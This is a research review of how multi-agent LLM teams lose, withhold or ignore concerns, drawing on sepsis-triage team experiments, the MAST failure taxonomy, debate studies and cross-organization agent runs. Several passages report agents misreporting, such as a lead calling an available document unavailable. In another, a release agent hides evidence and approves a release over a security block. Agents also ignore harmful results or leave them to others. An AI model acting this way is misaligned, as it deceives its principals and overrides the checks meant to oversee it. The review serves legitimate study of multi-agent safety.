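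In the lookup task, one agent has a table and another knows which entry is needed. When the Qwen3.5-27B agent with the table had to choose which entries to send within a 64-token limit, without knowing the question, the other agent received the right entry in 19 of 100 cases. When the other agent could ask first, all 100 answers were correct. Similarly, in the missing-approval case, the human could ask the reviewer directly whether anything should stop the document from going out, instead of relying on the planner to guess what matters.

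This only works if the question reaches the reader. A small Gemma model left it out of 32 of 50 exchanges. Qwen3.5-9B's reader usually gave confident answers even when it didn't receive the question. In 17 of its 18 errors, it gave its answer a probability of 0 or 1. Having the reader review the same messages didn't help either, and changed only 4 of its 900 predictions. The last reader's confidence is therefore no evidence that the message was complete.

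### When a problem is nobody's job

An agent may also fail to raise a problem because it never looked for one. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had teams of nine Claude agents build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A manager agent split the job into eight parts and gave one to each coding agent. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose a balance between the two.

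With Claude Mythos Preview, software built by a team had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than software built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer can't infer how a model will behave in a team from its general ability or from one task.

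Another Claude model read the logs and recorded whether any agent had run the finished software on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. It also recorded whether agents said someone else should fix the problem, rationalized it or ignored it. Averaged across models, at least one agent noticed harm in 27% of ordinary team runs on the sepsis task. In Mythos Preview's runs, teams tested the software and discovered problems less often than single agents, and were less likely to try to fix the problems they found. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders, who are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present.

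The single agent's advantage on the sepsis task, averaged over all models, was 24.1 points. Controlling for whether anyone tested the software reduced this to 18.4 points, adding whether anyone noticed harm reduced it to 16.8, and adding whether anyone tried a fix reduced it to 3.9. By this measure, the three behaviors account for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the recommender task, so diffusion of responsibility can't be the whole explanation. These percentages are based on behavior that the researchers observed rather than assigned, and the model that labeled the logs had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels.

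The researchers tried various ways of organizing the team. The table shows the gain in safety score, in percentage points, over the ordinary team:

| Arrangement | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically clear) | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not statistically clear) |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and safety document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

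The safety lead is a coding agent that is responsible for the whole system and may change any file. The safety document is a specification that the manager writes before dividing up the work and shares with everyone. The document hardly changed how often agents checked for problems, so it probably worked by making each agent more cautious. Using the lead and the document together was the most reliable. On the recommender task, the lead alone helped less than a group chat.

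Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, neither telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety nor requiring agents to report concerns to the manager was enough. The reporting result is discouraging because chains depend on that kind of reporting. The requirement probably fell short because agents can only report problems they notice.

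The safety score rewards treating more patients, including those without sepsis, so a higher score partly reflects a different balance between safety and cost, not only better teamwork.

### Adding the two ends of the chain

For a concern to make a difference after $n$ hops, someone has to notice it, raise it, get it through the relays and have the last reader act on it:

$$P = P(\text{noticed}) \times P(\text{raised}) \times S(n) \times P(\text{acted on})$$

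As before, each factor covers only the cases that got past the previous one. The relay experiments estimate $S(n)$, and the experiments in this section give some idea of the other factors.

HiddenBench's low scores don't mean that a single concern goes unmentioned 70% of the time, because a group usually needs all of its members' facts. GPT-4.1 was right 32.1% of the time in groups of four, and 92.6% of the time when every fact was disclosed. If it succeeds only when all four facts come up, and they do so independently, the chance that an agent raises its fact is roughly

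$$\left(\frac{0.321}{0.926}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.77$$

A single fact would then be both raised and used about 71% of the time, even if no relay lost anything. This estimate is crude, partly because the 92.6% comes from only 18 tasks. The 0.77 rate may also fall as groups grow. If it held, groups of seven should be right about 15% of the time, but they were right 2.3% of the time, though that figure comes from only five tasks.

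Agents are probably less likely to act on an objection than on these hidden facts, because the facts helped them reach a goal they already had, while an objection gets in the way of one. Agents also sometimes drop a correct minority answer in debates.

It isn't clear whether a chain would do better or worse than a discussion. In a discussion, an agent can bring up a fact later and others can ask for it, whereas a reviewer in a chain may be able to send only one message. But the reviewer's job is to report problems, and the agents in HiddenBench didn't have that job.

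The closest thing to a test of longer chains is Srinivasan and colleagues' third task, in which agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. The researchers compared a flat team with one in which a partner delegated through four managers. With Opus 4.7 and prompts that put business first, the flat team scored 0.81 points below a single agent on a seven-point ethics scale, and the layered team scored 0.95 below. But in only the four scenarios with complete data, the order reversed, with gaps of 0.68 for the flat team and 0.51 for the layered one, so the extra layer may have made no difference.

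## Withheld and ignored information in records of failed runs

The experiments described so far planted a fact, a warning or a requirement and tracked what happened to it. Researchers can also collect records of failed runs and work out why they failed. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent systems. In its October 2025 results, failing to share information accounts for 0.85% of the labeled failures, and ignoring another agent's input accounts for 1.9%. Those figures look small beside the results of the handoff experiments, where some kinds of handoff deactivated nearly every stop requirement, and the tests of split information, where groups were usually wrong. Much of the gap arises because the percentages are shares of all labeled failures, not rates at which information was lost.

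### How a failure taxonomy is made

Cemri and colleagues built MAST, a failure taxonomy (a list of defined kinds of failure), by annotating records of runs. They used grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers derive their categories from the material instead of starting with a hypothesis. Annotators read more than 150 records, averaging over 15,000 lines each, from five systems. They wrote a short description of each problem, compared it with earlier ones, and grouped similar problems until they found nothing new in further records. Each annotator spent more than 20 hours on this.

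A list like this is only useful if different people apply it in the same way. To test that, three annotators independently labeled the same five records, and the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Correcting for chance matters when failures are rare. Two people who each mark a failure at random in 10% of records will agree 82% of the time, mostly because both leave it unmarked. If two annotators who mark failures at that same rate agree 91% of the time, kappa is only 0.5.

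The annotators' agreement on the first five records was very weak, with a kappa of 0.24. They then split, merged and redefined categories, and reached 0.92 and 0.84 on two new sets of five records. An earlier version of the list, in the workshop paper *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had 18 kinds of failure in four groups, while MAST has 14 in three groups.

People can't read thousands of records this long, so Cemri and colleagues gave the definitions and some examples to OpenAI's o1 model and had it label the rest.

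### The phone agent

MAST sorts 14 failures into three groups, which cover how developers specified the system, how the agents worked together, and how the result was checked. Two of the failures bear directly on lost concerns, though MAST has no separate label for softening them. "Information withholding" means that an agent doesn't share important information with another agent that needs it. "Ignored other agent's input" means that an agent doesn't properly consider information or advice it receives.

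The main example of withholding comes from AppWorld, where a supervisor directs agents that each operate one service, such as email or music. The supervisor told the phone agent to log in but supplied a username in the wrong format. The phone agent had information that the service required a different format but didn't pass it on. The supervisor didn't request clarification about the login details, and the task failed after repeated attempts.

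An annotator can catch this case because the record contains what the phone agent knew. An annotator who looks at the supervisor instead could also label the example "fail to ask for clarification". Worked examples in MAST's appendix label the same silence in different ways.

### What 0.85% is a percentage of

The October percentages for all 14 failures add up to 100, so they are shares of labels, and one run can have several labels. The 0.85% for withheld information and the 1.9% for ignored input therefore don't show how many runs had each failure. In a separate count of 400 runs with open models, the annotating model found withheld information in 2 runs (0.5%) and ignored input in 96 (24%), so reading the 1.9% as a share of runs would greatly understate how often those agents ignored each other.

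Earlier versions also gave quite different figures:

| Version | Runs | Withheld information | Ignored input |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 151 | 6.02% of labels | 4.71% of labels |
| April 2025 | Over 200 | 1.66% | 0.17% |
| October 2025 | 1,642 | 0.85% | 1.9% |

The March percentages fit a total of 382 labels, which would include 23 for withheld information and 18 for ignored input. The April percentages fit a total of 601 labels, which would include 10 for withheld information and 1 for ignored input. Both counts fell even though the number of runs grew, so new runs alone can't explain the change. Either Cemri and colleagues replaced some of the earlier runs or the annotator applied the labels differently. The researchers did change some of the tasks between versions.

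In March, 23 labels in 151 runs would have meant that agents withheld information in up to 15% of runs. That is far more often than "almost never", although both findings come from the same research group using nearly the same list.

The annotating model's reported accuracy doesn't settle which figure is best, because it was measured on only ten records. In the March version, Cemri and colleagues compared the model's labels with those of human experts. They reported that it found 77% of the failures the experts had marked (a recall of 0.77) and that about one in six of its labels was wrong (a precision of 0.83). At March's average of 2.5 labels per run, ten records contain about 25 labels, of which one or two would be for withheld information. At the October rate, there would most likely be none. The recall therefore mostly reflects common failures and is almost no evidence of how well the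 model finds rare ones.

It also measures the model against people who read the same records. If neither the people nor the model can tell that an agent withheld information, the omission doesn't lower the recall.

### Debates in which agents see each other's answers

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates in which teams of usually three, five or seven agents answered questions or wrote code. In most debates, each agent answered alone in the first round, then saw the others' answers, explanations and confidence scores and could revise its own answer. The researchers kept the 3,211 debates that ran for more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. Models did most of the labeling. The study's percentages are shares of debates, unlike MAST's.

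"Poor information sharing" appeared in 29 debates, or 0.9%. This is unsurprising, because the software automatically passed on each agent's answer and explanation, though an agent could still leave evidence out of its explanation.

A failure this rare is also easy to miss when building the list. If one debate in 110 has it, a random sample of 50 debates contains no example 64% of the time. Pitre and colleagues found all their broad categories in samples of 50, but poor information sharing was among the last of the detailed labels to appear.

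The label for ignored or weakly challenged evidence and reasoning appeared in 156 debates (4.9%). In 62.1% of the debates, agents kept a mistaken interpretation after someone had offered a correction or an alternative. Pitre and colleagues call this "persistent wrong framing after correction" and count it as failed recovery, a broad category that covers 94.9% of the debates. If everyone read a reviewer's objection and nobody acted on it, the debate could easily be counted as failed recovery but not as ignored evidence.

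The 94.9% figure needs careful interpretation. Failed recovery means that a group had a chance to correct an error but didn't find, or didn't keep, the better answer. That describes almost any debate that ended wrong after an agent had said something better. To find out which errors matter, Pitre and colleagues also had a model look for errors in 500 debates that ended with the right answer, without telling it the outcomes. It found at least one error in 91.2% of them.

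| Kind of error | Debates that succeeded | Debates that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Failed recovery (all kinds) | 37% | 94% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |
| Flawed consensus (all kinds) | 51% | 93% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Poor coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools and evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Communication | 35% | 18% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, so finding one doesn't help predict how a debate will end. But if half of all debates fail, a debate with persistent wrong framing fails 60 / (60 + 8) = 88% of the time.

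However, the researchers used different instructions for the two groups. The model that labeled failed debates knew they had failed and had to explain why, which probably inflated the right-hand column for recovery and consensus. In the last row, communication errors, which include poor information sharing, seem to be twice as common in successful debates. Pitre and colleagues attribute this to minor problems that the model labeled under the neutral instructions but not under the failure-focused ones, so they interpret only large gaps. The number of communication errors an annotator finds also seems to depend a good deal on what the annotator is looking for.

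Pitre and colleagues obtained another result without relying on anyone's labels, by comparing each agent's first answer with the group's final one. Sometimes only a minority of agents started with the right answer. The last column gives the share of cases in the two middle columns where the group ended up right.

| Agents in the team | Correct minority, right final answer | Correct minority, wrong final answer | Share ending right |
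|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9% of debates | 11.4% of debates | 41% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 14.7% | 22% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 17.7% | 12% |

A correct minority was far less likely to prevail in a team of seven than in a team of three. The larger teams also included additional models, which may have contributed to the difference. But when the researchers compared teams on the same questions, going from three agents to seven again increased the suppression of correct minorities, without significantly changing the overall failure rate. These agents weren't relaying anything, so the loss is in the last factor in the chain, the chance that a reader acts on what it reads.

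When agents agreed too early, they later ignored a correction in 16.5% of cases, 1.62 times the rate in comparable debates without early agreement. This doesn't prove that agreeing early caused them to ignore it, but it is a reason for a reviewer to object before the planners settle on a plan.

### Agents that work for different people

Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had its own principal, the person or organization it worked for. Each agent had a separate container with private documents, tools and instructions, and agents could communicate only by message. The agents ran on 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. Their tasks included drafting legal documents, handling security incidents and negotiating contracts.

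This setup removes one of the main obstacles to finding omissions, because the researchers knew which agent held which document and could compare an agent's claims with a log of its actions. In one task, a lead agent assigned to draft a fee letter reported that the commitment letter was "not available for review", though another agent in its directory had it. The lead had contacted none of the three other agents. An annotator who had only the lead's report would probably have taken it as an honest statement that the commitment letter was missing.

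Shekkizhar and colleagues sorted the failures they found into 20 kinds. They make claims about which failures occur, not how often, partly because they relied on automated tagging. Several kinds involve information that one party had and another needed.

Lead agents often filed their work before other agents had replied. In another legal task, a specialist held an expert report that the lead needed. The lead filed its memorandum while the specialist was waiting for a third agent, so the specialist could no longer deliver its assessment. The memorandum still scored 0.95 out of 1.

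Early filing was more common in larger teams, as expected when the lead has more replies to wait for. If each agent independently has a 90% chance of replying before the lead files, the lead files too early 10% of the time with one agent and 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of the time with four. Larger teams also had more timeouts and more agents waiting for each other.

Delegated tasks often dropped, narrowed or broadened the principal's limits, such as price ceilings, caps on renewal prices and approval gates (points where work must wait for someone's approval). In a related failure involving a request for a customer discount, a coordinator asked a legal specialist whether there was an official decision. The specialist sent one that approved the discount on conditions, including a 7% cap on renewal increases. The coordinator never passed it to the agent in charge of the customer database, so neither the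 decision nor its conditions were recorded there.

In the case closest to the missing approval, a security agent blocked a software release because it couldn't rule out a malicious package. The release agent, which had private instructions to cover up the problem, refused to share the file that would have settled the question and approved the release. The run scored 0.88. The release agent had received a clearly worded block, but it had the power to ignore it.

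Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. In one task, only one agent could reach the web. It tried its built-in tool twice, was refused both times, and told the others it had no access, although an ordinary command would have worked. None of the other agents asked it to try again, and the team scored zero.

The separate containers partly explain the result of zero in more than 2,500 runs. An agent can't open a document on another agent's machine, so often it could only have asked again. Agents did redo calculations and compare claims with records they already had. One security analyst noticed that the lead had isolated the wrong computer, and objected. The lead, which was also covering something up, refused to change its decision. The analyst then named the right computer in the text of its own report but entered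 the wrong one in the field for the isolated machine.

Agents were more careful when the task's procedure required a check. A release agent that had to run a numerical test on a new model file rejected the first version and approved a later one only when the test showed a difference of zero. This suggests addressing the missing approval by making the planner open the approval record as a fixed step, because it probably won't do so unprompted.

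### Why omissions are hard to count

Withholding information is harder to spot than repeating a step, because a repeated step appears twice in the record and an omission leaves no entry. To notice the omission, an annotator has to know what the agent knew, remember it through thousands of lines, and recognize that another agent needed it. If the reviewer in the approval case noticed the gap only in reasoning that the software didn't save, no annotator could tell that the reviewer had withheld anything.

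Even when annotators notice a loss, they may file it under another heading. Shekkizhar and colleagues matched each of their failures to the closest one in MAST:

| What happened | Closest label in MAST |
|---|---|
| The lead never contacts an agent that has a needed document | Fail to ask for clarification |
| The lead files before a reply arrives | Premature termination |
| A delegated task drops or changes a limit | Disobey task specification |
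| An agent notices a contradiction and carries on | Incorrect verification |
| A coordinator doesn't use or pass on a reply | Ignored other agent's input |

None of these matches information withholding. The only failure they match to that label is the opposite, where an agent reveals something its principal wanted kept private. In MAST's own results, the first four labels in the table make up about a third of the total, though most of those cases probably have nothing to do with lost information. If one in ten did, that would add more than three percentage points, about four times the 0.85% for withholding.

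Pitre and colleagues' labels for debates have the same problem. One label covers tool results and evidence that were "ignored or not shared", so it doesn't distinguish between agents withholding information and agents ignoring it. It applies to 300 debates, ten times as many as the label for poor information sharing.

Records of failed runs also miss information lost in runs that succeed. In the earlier product-matching task, most discussions that left out the order's temperature requirement still ended in the right answer, so a researcher who collected only failures would have missed them. This doesn't necessarily lower the percentages, because omissions that cause failures are overrepresented among failures. But most losses go unrecorded, including lost warnings about dangers that didn't materialize. Pitre and colleagues avoid part of this problem by also comparing failed debates with successful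 ones, but a memorandum that scores 0.95 without the expert report still counts as a success in any such comparison.

The largest difference from the experiments is in the denominator. Sun and colleagues' deactivation rates are shares of handoffs that had a stop requirement to lose. MAST's are shares of all labels, from runs in which there may have been no concern at all. If $c$ is the share of runs in which an agent has a concern, $\ell$ the chance that the concern gets lost, $d$ the chance that the annotator detects the loss and labels it correctly, and $L$ the average number of labels per run, then the reported share of labels is

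$$\frac{c \times \ell \times d}{L}$$

With March's average of 2.5 labels per run, very different situations give the same result:

| Runs with a concern | Concerns lost | Losses detected | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 100% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 40% | 100% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 40% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 4% | 100% | 0.8% |

All of the inputs except the 2.5 are invented. A figure like MAST's 0.85% could therefore occur whether agents lose every concern they have or hardly any. To find out which, a researcher would have to list the concerns in each run before looking at what happened to them.

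### The case that other failures really do dominate

The low figures partly reflect how few chances agents had to withhold information. An agent can withhold something only if it knows what another agent needs, and in many of these systems that seldom happens. Agents in the debates saw each other's answers, and many of MAST's agents worked on shared software projects. Concerns may also be rare because agents fail to notice problems. In most ordinary team runs of the sepsis experiments, no agent noticed any harm, so there was no warning to lose.

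Descriptions from human annotators who hadn't seen the list also support the taxonomies. Pitre and colleagues asked three people to read each of 200 failed debates and describe what went wrong in their own words, and the list covered 93.4% of the problems they described. If unshared information had been a common and visible cause of failure, they would presumably have mentioned it often. This is decent evidence about omissions that a reader can spot, but not about those a reader would miss.

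Sometimes no agent has the information. When Pitre and colleagues gave teams access to documents for questions that require linking several facts, the failure rate fell from 74.6% to 36.4%, a far larger effect than any change to the team's structure had. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in single agents diagnosing faults in computer systems. In failed diagnoses, the agent had usually never fetched the decisive evidence, and it rarely ignored evidence it had.

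That is evidence against the idea that models habitually disregard what they read, at least when they work alone, with no majority to agree with and no colleague's plan to protect. The order of the evidence still mattered. When Jha and colleagues rearranged the investigation to lead from the symptoms to the cause, without adding information, the agents' rate of consistently correct diagnoses improved by 14% to 70%. They attribute this to early wrong beliefs that persist despite later evidence. Similarly, corrections fared worse in debates where agents had already agreed.

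Withheld information probably causes only a small share of failures in systems like those in MAST. But these systems, running on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3, failed at 41% to 87% of their tasks in the April version, often because agents repeated steps or didn't do what they had just reasoned they should. As newer models make fewer of these basic mistakes, lost information will account for a growing share of failures, even if agents lose no more of it than before.
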